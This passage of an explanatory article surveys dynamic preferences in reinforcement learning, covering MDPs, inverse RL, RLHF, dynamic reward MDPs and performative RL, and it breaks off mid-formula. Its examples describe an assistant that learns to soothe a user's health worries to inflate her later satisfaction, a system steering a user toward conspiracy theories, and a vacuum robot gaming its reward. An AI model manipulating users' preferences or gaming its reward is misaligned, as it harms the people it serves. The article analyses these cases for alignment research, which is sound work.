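# Reward functions that change with an agent's actions: dynamic preferences in reinforcement learning

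## Rewards, preferences and the assumption that they stay fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from numerical rewards. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number for how well that step went, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. In the textbook form of the theory, the reward function is part of the problem's definition and stays the same however the agent behaves.

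A fixed reward function suits chess, where the value of winning does not change. It is less suitable when rewards represent what a person wants, because preferences may shift as people form habits, get bored and respond to what others show them. A chatbot or recommender system that deals with one person for months may itself alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. Researchers who study dynamic preferences look for ways to describe such cases mathematically and ask what a system should aim at in them. Economists and philosophers met the problem earlier, when they asked how much a person's future wishes should count against her present ones.

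### The Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain the model with the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The *state* is the agent's situation, here whether the battery is high or low. The *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or to go and recharge. *Transition* probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. The *reward* is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot.

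A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps that count, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *cumulative reward*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting.

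Sutton and Barto leave most of the robot's quantities as letters, so this example assumes that searching finds 2 cans on average, waiting 1 and recharging none. Searching on a high battery drains it to low half the time. Searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time, which gives a reward of −3 instead of any cans, and rescuers then return the robot fully charged. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. With one step left and a low battery, searching is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the robot should wait. With more steps left, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the best total the robot can expect from the state that follows.

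| Steps left | High battery, best total | Low battery: search | Low battery: wait | Low battery: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.5 |

So with a horizon of three steps, the robot should give up a can now and recharge. Discounting can reverse this choice. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and three steps left, waiting is worth 1.75 and recharging about 1.38, so the robot should wait.

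The table's comparison of 3.5 with 3 makes sense only because a can on the third step is worth the same as a can on the first. If the office manager stopped caring about cans after step one, the totals would add up numbers from two different scales, and "the best policy" would no longer have a clear meaning. Sutton and Barto guard against one version of this problem by placing the computation of reward outside the agent by convention, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This convention is harder to maintain when the rewards come from a person whom the agent's actions can affect.

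### Getting a reward from people

The simplest method is to write the reward by hand. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that receives −1 for every step it spends in a maze, which encourages it to get out quickly. They also warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it may find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar, well-known mistake. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. A hand-written reward reflects what its author wanted when writing it, and it stays the same until somebody edits it.

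Often nobody can write down the reward function. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims and can hardly say how much weight each one gets. They propose observing an expert and searching for a weighted sum of known features that the expert's driving would maximise. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell stress that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs a further rule for picking one. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good.

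Real people also make mistakes, and much later work allows for them with what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of imperfect choice in the field, Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

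At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time.

IRL assumes a fixed reward when it pools observations, because it treats a driver's behavior on Monday and on Friday as evidence about the same reward function. If the driver was in a hurry on Monday and had become cautious by Friday, the algorithm cannot infer that her reward function changed. It can fit a compromise that describes neither day, or it can lower $\beta$ and treat the difference as error.

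Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also criticized IRL for treating the person as if nobody were watching her. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain, and show where the spare supplies are than to make the coffee efficiently. The researchers therefore recast the problem as a two-player game, cooperative IRL, in which the person and the robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$, and updates it by watching her actions.

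In their office-supplies example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1 - \theta$ the value of a staple. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person has $\theta = 0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she considered only the first round, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that expects this would learn only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

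All this depends on $\theta$ staying fixed. In the formal definition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call its possible values "static reward parameters", and the game draws $\theta$ once, before the first move. If the person's $\theta$ fell from 0.52 to 0.3 between her turn and the robot's, the move she chose to teach the robot her preference would mislead it. The robot would make 50 of each, which would still give her a reward of 50, while 90 staples would have given her 63.

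Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less of people, who only have to compare examples of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. One neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. A second network learned a policy that scored well under those predictions, and its new behaviour supplied clips for further comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward seems hard to write by hand. Developers of language models later adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of clips.

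To get from comparisons to rewards, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's reward, gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

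Two items with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An item whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. To allow for mistakes, they assumed that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted chance never exceeds 95%. The reward model is then trained to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes this method as the default way to train a reward model from comparisons in RLHF.

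The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute amount of value. The same work calls Bradley–Terry "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and one thing the approximation omits is when each comparison was made. Suppose someone prefers A to B nine times in ten during the spring and B to A nine times in ten during the autumn. If the training data contain equally many comparisons from each season, the pooled record is an even split. The best-fitting model then gives A and B the same reward and predicts indifference, even though the person had a strong preference in both seasons.

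Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that can cope with a reward that may be "non-stationary", by which they mean that their estimate of the reward changes as answers come in. They assume that what they are estimating stays fixed. This is a fair assumption for a backflip, since few people change their idea of a good backflip within an hour, but it is doubtful for an assistant that somebody uses for years. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that existing methods for aligning AI systems with people's wishes still make this assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise list static preferences among the assumptions of alignment with "human rewards".

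### Three ways for a reward to depend on behaviour

A person's reward can depend on her own past actions. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such satiation counts as a changed reward, and a modeller can often keep the reward function fixed by adding "has eaten" to the state. Habits and acquired tastes are harder to explain away. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues use as an example, doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, so what she wants at the end depends on how she happened to begin. In all these cases, the person who acts is also the person who judges the result.

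With an assistant, the system chooses actions and a person evaluates them, but the system's choices may change how she evaluates. If the system learns to maximise her ratings, it can raise them by serving her better or by making her easier to please, and the sum of rewards does not show which it has done.

The last possibility is that payoffs change while people's preferences stay the same. If a navigation app sends every driver down a quiet street, the street soon becomes busy, though the drivers still want a short trip. The payoff from recommending the street depends on the whole policy in use, because the environment has adapted to that policy. Performative reinforcement learning studies this case.

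Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a story that shows why the difference matters. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The methods described above help little here. An assistant with a hand-written ban would keep refusing her. A cooperative-IRL assistant would treat both requests as evidence about a single $\theta$ that was settled before the first, so it would have to conclude that one of them expressed badly what she had wanted all along.

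Suppose Alice's preference changed because of her own behavior. She ate well for two months, grew tired of it and now misses burgers. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her current wishes. One could favor her current wishes out of respect for her autonomy, or argue that she gave the earlier instruction to stop herself from giving in to such a craving.

In a second version of the story, also from Carroll and colleagues, the assistant causes the change. Its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health earned more reward than encouraging her to eat well. As an invented example, suppose encouragement leaves her satisfaction at 5 on each of ten evenings, for a total of 50, while a soothing talk lowers it to 0 on the first evening but raises it to 8 on the other nine, for a total of 72. An algorithm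 that maximises the total will choose the talk. Alice ends up truly satisfied and would say so if asked, though she might have been horrified at the outset to learn what would happen. Her later approval is weak evidence that the assistant served her well, because the assistant helped to produce it.

Suppose instead that thousands of people use the same assistant, its refusals reduce a fast-food chain's sales, and the chain adds healthy dishes to its menu. Alice asks to order from there because she still wants to eat well. Her earlier self would not object, and the assistant only needs to know what is on the menu.

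The assistant's log could contain the same two requests in each of these cases, so a method that fits a reward to the log alone cannot distinguish the cases. It would also need a model of how $\theta$ changes from one step to the next and what causes the change. The dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues provides a way to specify such a model.

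## Writing a changing reward into the decision process

Water is worth a lot to a thirsty animal and little to one that has just drunk its fill, so drinking seems to change its own reward. Cases like this are the easiest to model, because a fuller description of the state usually turns them into an ordinary MDP. That method fails when a person's earlier and later selves disagree about the same step, and Carroll and colleagues designed the DR-MDP for such disagreements.

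### Thirst, habits and boredom

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards from the body's needs. Through homeostasis, an animal keeps variables such as its temperature or water level near a desired value, called the set point. In this theory, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes it, the animal's condition is a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, and its drive is the distance from that point to the set point. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive.

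In an example with one variable, the water level starts at 4, has a set point of 10, and rises by 2 with each drink. The reward is the fall in the squared distance from the set point. Squaring the distance makes large shortages count for more.

| Drink | Level before | Level after | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
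| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If the state contains only the outside world, say a glass within reach, the agent has to give drinking one value. The average over these four drinks is 8, which beats the 0 for leaving the glass alone. So the agent goes on drinking, and the fifth drink costs it 12. The trouble disappears if the modeller adds the level $x$ to the state. The reward for a drink is then

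$$(10 - x)^2 - (10 - x - 2)^2 = 4(9 - x)$$

This formula and the rule that a drink moves the level from $x$ to $x + 2$ both stay fixed, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again. The reward appeared to change only because the state lacked a variable. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* takes the same approach, treating the body's internal dynamics as part of the agent's environment. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* says that most theories of reinforcement learning ignore the body's role, and argues that a nutrient's value as a reward should depend on appetite.

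Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. With one variable the reason is easy to see. Let $D_t$ be the squared distance at step $t$, so that the reward is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. With a discount factor below 1 and no final step, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The animal cannot change $D_0$, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later distances small, especially the earliest ones. This depends on discounting. Without it, the rewards over a finite horizon add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so an animal that stayed thirsty all day and drank just before the end would earn as much reward as one that drank at once.

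Economists have modelled habits in a similar way. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy describe a consumer whose past consumption builds up a stock that shrinks over time. The stock affects how much she enjoys consuming now, and addiction can arise when a larger stock makes further consumption sufficiently more valuable. She foresees these effects and plans for them. The invented numbers below give a simple version, in which smoking today creates a habit for tomorrow and one day without smoking removes it.

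| | Abstain today | Smoke today |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 5 | 7 |
| Habit | −2 | 3 |

The habit makes her worse off whether or not she smokes, but it raises her gain from smoking from 2 to 5. Suppose $\gamma = 0.6$ and there is no final day. If she has no habit, she should never start, because abstaining for good is worth 12.5 and taking up smoking is worth 11.5. If she already has the habit, she should keep it, because smoking for good is worth 7.5 and quitting is worth 5.5. (A more patient smoker, with $\gamma$ above about 0.71, should quit.) Two people with the same reward function and the same patience may therefore behave in opposite ways for life, and someone who didn't know about their habits would probably say they had different tastes.

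Becker thought economists should look for explanations of this sort. He and George Stigler wrote in 1977 that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". Carroll and colleagues quote this remark to disagree with it. They accept that modeling changing tastes can add needless complexity, but they think AI systems' influence on people is too important to leave out.

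A person whose preferences stay fixed can also reverse her plans if she doesn't discount the future exponentially. Carroll and colleagues trace this explanation to Robert Strotz, who showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting, the $\gamma^t$ of the standard model, leads people to stick to their plans when they reconsider them. Suppose someone divides the value of each reward by one plus the delay in days. Today, a reward of 15 on day 11 is worth 1.25 to her and a reward of 10 on day 10 is worth 0.91, so she prefers the larger one. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 7.5, so she takes the smaller. Anyone watching her might think she had changed her mind about the rewards themselves.

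Boredom can be modelled with a variant of the *bandit problem*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and has to learn how much reward each one gives. In the standard version, every option has a fixed average reward, so the agent only needs to find the best option and stay with it. With satiation, an option gives less reward after recent use and recovers with rest. For example, suppose a listener's enjoyment of song A is 10 if the previous song was different and 4 if it was also A, while the values for song B are 7 and 3. Playing A all the time soon gives 4 per play, while alternating gives 8.5 on average. Once the state includes the previous song, the reward here is also a fixed function of the state and the song chosen.

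All these examples have a single standard of evaluation, and the person could endorse it at any time. Someone who is thirsty now will agree that a fourth glass would be worth little to her after three. The standard would change if heavy drinking raised the set point from 10 to 14. At a level of 10, another drink would be worth −4 by the old set point and 12 by the new one. A modeller can add the set point to the state to record which one is in force, but this gives no reason to prefer either valuation.

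### The dynamic reward MDP

Carroll and colleagues define a DR-MDP as a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$ with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states.
- $\Theta$ is the set of reward parameters. Each $\theta$ in it stands for a condition the person could be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state together with each next reward parameter.
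- $R_\theta$ is the reward function that goes with $\theta$. Every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ has its own, and together they form a family.

In most of their examples, an AI system takes the actions and $\theta$ belongs to the person it serves. The transition function covers both the world and the person because one action can change both, and changes in the world can change the person. It also allows $\theta$ to change while the system does nothing.

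The family of reward functions is the main difference from an ordinary MDP. Each $R_\theta$ assigns a number to every possible step, including steps that happen while the person has some other $\theta$, so each step has one value for each reward parameter. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one reward parameter.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method of reward learning would produce if someone applied it to her in her present condition. Applying it to the same person 80 years apart would almost certainly produce two different functions. They doubt that a person has one true reward function. Even if she did, researchers could find it only with a perfect model of how her answers depart from what she truly wants, or a way to put her in an ideal frame of mind before asking, and Carroll and colleagues consider both out of reach.

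In the cooking game, a version of *Overcooked*, a player can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups on plates. Her $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she enjoys the onion job. $R_\theta$ gives each step the points it scores, plus $\theta$ for an onion or $1 - \theta$ for a plate. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A robot partner can steer her by blocking the plates, because she also cares about the score and will switch to onions if that is the only way to raise it.

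A soup takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. If the player starts at $\theta = 0$, the three onions raise $\theta$ to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. By her initial reward function, the whole soup is worth 26. By her reward function just before she delivers the plate, it is worth 27.75. Valuing each step by the reward function she has when she takes it gives 26.375. Her behaviour is the same in all three calculations, and the definition of a DR-MDP does not specify which total to use.

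It does allow a precise statement of when such differences matter. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total when $R_\theta$ applies at every step, whatever the person's actual $\theta$ may be at the time:

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r^\theta_0 + r^\theta_1 + \dots + r^\theta_{H-1}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r^\theta_t$ is the value of step $t$ by $R_\theta$.

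If a policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ in $\Theta$, it is natural to call it optimal for the whole problem. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*.

The definition depends on which reward parameters $\Theta$ contains. Carroll and colleagues include only reachable ones, which some policy has a chance of bringing about. Adding the reward parameters of an all-knowing version of the person, whom she could never become, might make a clear problem ambiguous, because a policy would then have to be optimal for that version of her too.

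### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. There is a single state, so only Bob's reward parameter changes. It has two possible values: $\theta_{\text{natural}}$, his starting value, and $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$, which makes him a conspiracy theorist. His next parameter is $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$ if the system shows him the theories and $\theta_{\text{natural}}$ if it does nothing, even if he was a conspiracy theorist a moment ago.

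| Reward function | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{natural}}$ | 10 | −100 |
| $R_{\text{influenced}}$ | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to all steps. Natural Bob does not want the system to show him the theories now or later, even if he has come to believe them by then. As a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them, even when he no longer believes them.

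Over three steps, doing nothing throughout is worth 30 under $R_{\text{natural}}$ and −300 under $R_{\text{influenced}}$, while showing the theories throughout is worth −300 and 300. Mixing the two actions is optimal under neither function, because each showing lowers the total by 110 under $R_{\text{natural}}$ and each step without one lowers it by 200 under $R_{\text{influenced}}$. Each reward function therefore has exactly one best course of action, and the two are opposites, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

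This result depends on the numbers. If the influenced Bob still valued the theories at 100 but valued being left alone at 150, his reward function would still differ from the natural Bob's, but both would favour doing nothing, so there would be no ambiguity.

The ambiguity does not depend on the units of the two rows. Dividing the second row by 100 gives −1 and 1, and the influenced Bob still wants to see the theories every time. This is useful because there may be no way to tell whether a point for one Bob is worth a point for the other. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between selves. Any total that mixes the rows requires such a comparison. If the system shows Bob the theories three times and each step counts at his valuation at the start of that step, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With the second row divided by 100, the total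 is −100 + 1 + 1 = −98.

### Why adding θ to the state does not settle the question

The water example suggests a simple remedy, making Bob's reward parameter part of the state. The state becomes the pair $(s_t, \theta_t)$, and one fixed reward function, $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, covers every case. Carroll and colleagues discuss this proposal under the name "factored MDPs", meaning MDPs whose state has several separate components.

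The first time the system shows Bob the theories, he is natural Bob before the step and influenced Bob after it, but the fixed reward function must assign the step a single number. That number could be −100 (his valuation before the step), 100 (his valuation after it), or 0 (the average). Each choice gives a valid reward function on the enlarged state.

Most people would probably use $\theta_t$, the parameter at the start of the step. Carroll and colleagues argue that this selects one particular objective, which they call real-time reward, and ignores $\theta_{t+1}$ for no stated reason. They compare it with seven other objectives. If a factored MDP instead leaves the choice open, it is as incomplete as a DR-MDP without an objective, and it also lacks notation for the alternatives.

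It also ignores that people care about what happens to them at times when they will feel differently. If each step counts only by Bob's valuation at that moment, the natural Bob's −100 applies to the first showing and never again while he remains a conspiracy theorist. But a person can object today to being happily manipulated next year, and a DR-MDP can represent that objection because $R_{\text{natural}}$ applies to next year's steps too.

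The remedy worked for water because the thirsty person and the sated person accept the same formula, $4(9 - x)$, so it does not matter which of them the modeller asks. Bob's two selves would write different formulas for the enlarged state, and enlarging it further would not make them agree.

Once somebody has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP is enough, as Carroll and colleagues prove. Let a trajectory $\xi$ be the full record of states, reward parameters and actions, and let the objective be a function $U(\xi)$ that gives each record a number. The proof builds a new MDP in three moves:

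1. The new state at each step is the entire history up to that point.
2. The transition function adds the latest action, state and reward parameter to the history.
3. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is $U(\xi)$.

Every trajectory then earns the same total as under the original objective, so the same policies are optimal, but the state space is much larger. After ten actions, Bob's problem has 1,024 possible histories, compared with two reward parameters. Some objectives need a smaller state space. Real-time reward, for example, needs only the current $\theta$. A fixed reward can always replace a changing one once someone has chosen $U$, but Bob's two selves disagree about which $U$ to choose.

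### What belongs in θ

Writing down a DR-MDP requires deciding what belongs in the reward parameter and what belongs in the state. Carroll and colleagues put into $\theta$ whatever is internal to the person and affects how she evaluates a step. That can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so they also call $\theta$ her cognitive state. They group these together because existing reward-learning methods do not separate them. Such a method may infer from people's clicks that they prefer clickbait, or from a poor chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose.

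Economists have long disagreed about what counts as a change of preference. A survey by George Loewenstein and co-authors, cited by Carroll and colleagues, lists habit formation, satiation, maturation and social influences among the sources of preference change. By that list, the smoker and the bored listener have changing preferences, though Stigler and Becker would have said that they do not.

Carroll and colleagues leave open in their formal definition what counts as a change of preference, although they think that satiation and changes of belief generally should not. Suppose a diner refuses a mushroom dish because she has just learned that the mushrooms are poisonous. She still wants to enjoy her dinner and stay healthy, so a modeller could put her belief into the state and leave her reward function unchanged.

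Say the dish is worth 5 to her if it is harmless and −50 if it is poisonous. If the reward depends on what she believes, a system that serves her a poisonous dish and hides the danger earns 5. To rule this out, the objective has to value the meal by whether it is actually poisonous. Carroll and colleagues suggest this kind of objective, which evaluates every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. Using it means trusting the judgment she would make if she were better informed over the one she actually makes, which they point out is also a normative choice.

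A modeler can put too much in $\theta$ or too much in the state. If hunger stays in $\theta$, the model will contain a hungry self and a full self who seem to be in conflict, an idea any real person would find silly. Putting too much in the state is worse, because "has become a conspiracy theorist" can go there as easily as "has eaten", and Bob's problem then looks just like thirst.

### The same numbers for harm and for benefit

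Diana is tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these values even to times when she will be tired and will not want a nudge.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's story the same actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's, so only the labels differ. Yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone will feel that the trainer should get Diana off the couch.

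If both reactions are correct, the preferences of the natural Bob and the energized Diana are the ones that should count. But an objective that depends only on the mathematical structure has to recommend the same thing in both stories. If it uses the person's initial preferences, Diana stays on the couch, and if it uses the preferences that the intervention produces, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even where a correct answer exists, the structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it.

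One could resist this conclusion by denying that the two cases differ. On this view, a trainer that overrules Diana is being paternalistic, because she has said that she does not want a nudge. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry themselves. The same rule, to respect the initial self's preferences, can then apply to both cases.

Another response is that the model is incomplete. If it matters that the system deceived Bob, or that Diana has wanted to get fit for years, then those facts belong in the model, and adding them would make the two problems different. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument partly relies on such omissions, but reply that nobody could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. How convincing this is depends on the product. The designer of a fitness app can decide to serve the energized Diana. A social media company cannot make that decision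 separately for every hobby, holiday destination and political party that its recommendations might lead people towards, so it needs a general rule of the kind the argument addresses.

### Rewards that depend on history

Bob's model leaves out how he came to believe the theories. A reward that depends on history can take this into account. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, contrast the usual reward function, which gives a number to a single transition, with a *non-Markovian* one, $R(\tau)$, which gives a number to a whole sequence $\tau$ of states and actions. Their example is a diner who wants dessert after the main course. A reward for the single step of eating dessert can't express this, because the dessert's value depends on what she has already eaten.

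A *reward machine* is a compact way to write such a reward as an automaton, a diagram of nodes and arrows with one node active at a time. Each arrow has a condition and a reward. When the condition is met, the machine moves along the arrow and gives the reward. The diner needs only three nodes, "no main course yet", "main course eaten" and "finished". Eating the main course moves the machine from the first node to the second and gives a reward of 0. Eating dessert then moves it to the third and gives 1. Eating dessert before the main course gives 0 and leaves the machine at the first node. The diner therefore gets a total reward of 1 for eating the main course and then dessert, but 0 for the reverse order unless a second dessert follows.

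The reward depends on the past only through the active node. Adding that node to the state therefore gives an ordinary MDP, as adding the water level did, and the agent does not have to store the entire history.

Klassen and colleagues remark that DR-MDPs resemble reward machines. In both, a factor besides the outside world determines the current reward, and events can change that factor. A reward machine for Bob would have two nodes, natural and influenced, and four arrows. Showing him the theories moves the machine to the influenced node or keeps it there, and doing nothing does the same for the natural node. But the resemblance is limited, because each arrow can carry only one reward. The designer must choose −100, 100 or some other number for the arrow from natural to influenced, which is the same choice that the enlarged state required.

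The diner's preference never changes, so this problem does not arise with her machine. Before, during and after the meal, she wants dessert last, and the nodes only track how far she has got. In a DR-MDP, a move from one $\theta$ to another is a change in the person, who may then evaluate the whole sequence differently.

History can still help with Bob and Diana. A designer could split the influenced node in two, one for if Bob found the theories himself and one for if the system steered him towards them, and count his approval only in the first case. For Alice, who told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food and later withdrew the instruction, a machine could give weight to her change of mind only if she repeated it a week later. Rules like these give an agent an explicit distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes to plan with, but the designer still has to decide which changes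 are legitimate.

A reward may need to depend on history even when nobody's preferences change. Klassen and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis (2023) that combining the preferences of people with different discount factors generally requires a non-Markovian reward. If one person has a discount factor of 0.9, another has 0.5, and both start with equal weight, then three steps later their rewards have weights of 0.729 and 0.125, so the patient person counts almost six times as much. The combined reward therefore depends on how much time has passed, even though each person's reward function has stayed the same.

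Even the most detailed history covers only what has happened in one run, but the payoff of the navigation app's quiet street depends on the whole policy in use.

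## When the reward responds to the whole policy

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the MDP to cases like the navigation app's quiet street. In their model, deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ with its own reward function $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$. The states, actions and discount factor stay the same. The idea comes from performative prediction, the study of forecasts that alter what they forecast, such as a traffic forecast that changes which roads people take.

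### Stable and optimal policies

The value of a policy now involves two policies, the one that chooses the actions and the one that the environment has adapted to. If $\pi$ chooses the actions and the environment has adapted to $\pi'$, the value is

$$V^{\pi}_{\pi'} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{\pi'}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The *performative value* of a policy is $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$, its value in the environment that it produces itself. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest performative value. A *performatively stable* policy $\pi_S$ is a best choice within its own environment:

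$$V^{\pi_S}_{\pi_S} \ge V^{\pi}_{\pi_S} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This second comparison evaluates each rival policy in the environment that $\pi_S$ produces, although deploying the rival would produce a different environment.

As an invented example, suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two items. It shows item A with probability $p$, and each showing of A earns $1 - p$, so A earns less the more often the site uses it. Item B always earns 0.4. The average reward per visitor is

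$$p(1-p) + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.6p - p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 0.3$, where it equals 0.49, but that policy is not stable. Each showing of A earns 0.7 there, so an analyst who treated the current rewards as fixed would advise the site to show A every time, and A would then earn nothing. The stable mix is $p = 0.6$, where both items earn 0.4, so no other mix looks better. Its value is also 0.4, the same as never showing A.

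In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) split the gap between a policy and the optimum into two terms. The first is what the site would gain by switching to the optimal policy if the environment stayed the same. At $p = 0.6$ this is zero, because every mix earns 0.4 there. The second is what the site would gain from the environment's response to the switch, which here accounts for the whole 0.09. The site cannot detect this second gain in data from the current environment. In the paper's own example, a bank's approval rate changes the credit scores of later applicants, so the best rule for today's applicants differs from the best rule once applicants' scores have responded to it.

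Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue for aiming at stability because it prevents a runaway loop in which each new model shifts the data and so gives its developers a reason to replace it. This practical advantage does not make the stable point a good one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same problem for forecasts, which can be perfectly accurate about the world they have helped to produce and still score arbitrarily badly.

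### Repeated retraining

Developers usually respond to a changed environment by retraining. The site deploys a policy, measures the resulting rewards, finds the policy that would be best if those rewards stayed fixed, and deploys that. Starting from $p = 0$, this process never settles. A single showing of A would earn 1, so the site switches entirely to A. Then A earns 0, so the site switches back to B. Over time it averages 0.2 per visitor, half of what B alone would earn.

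Mandal and colleagues steady the process with *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme policies. In a simplified version for the news site, the penalty is $(\lambda/2)p^2$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the last policy showed A with probability $p_t$, the site now chooses the $p$ that maximises

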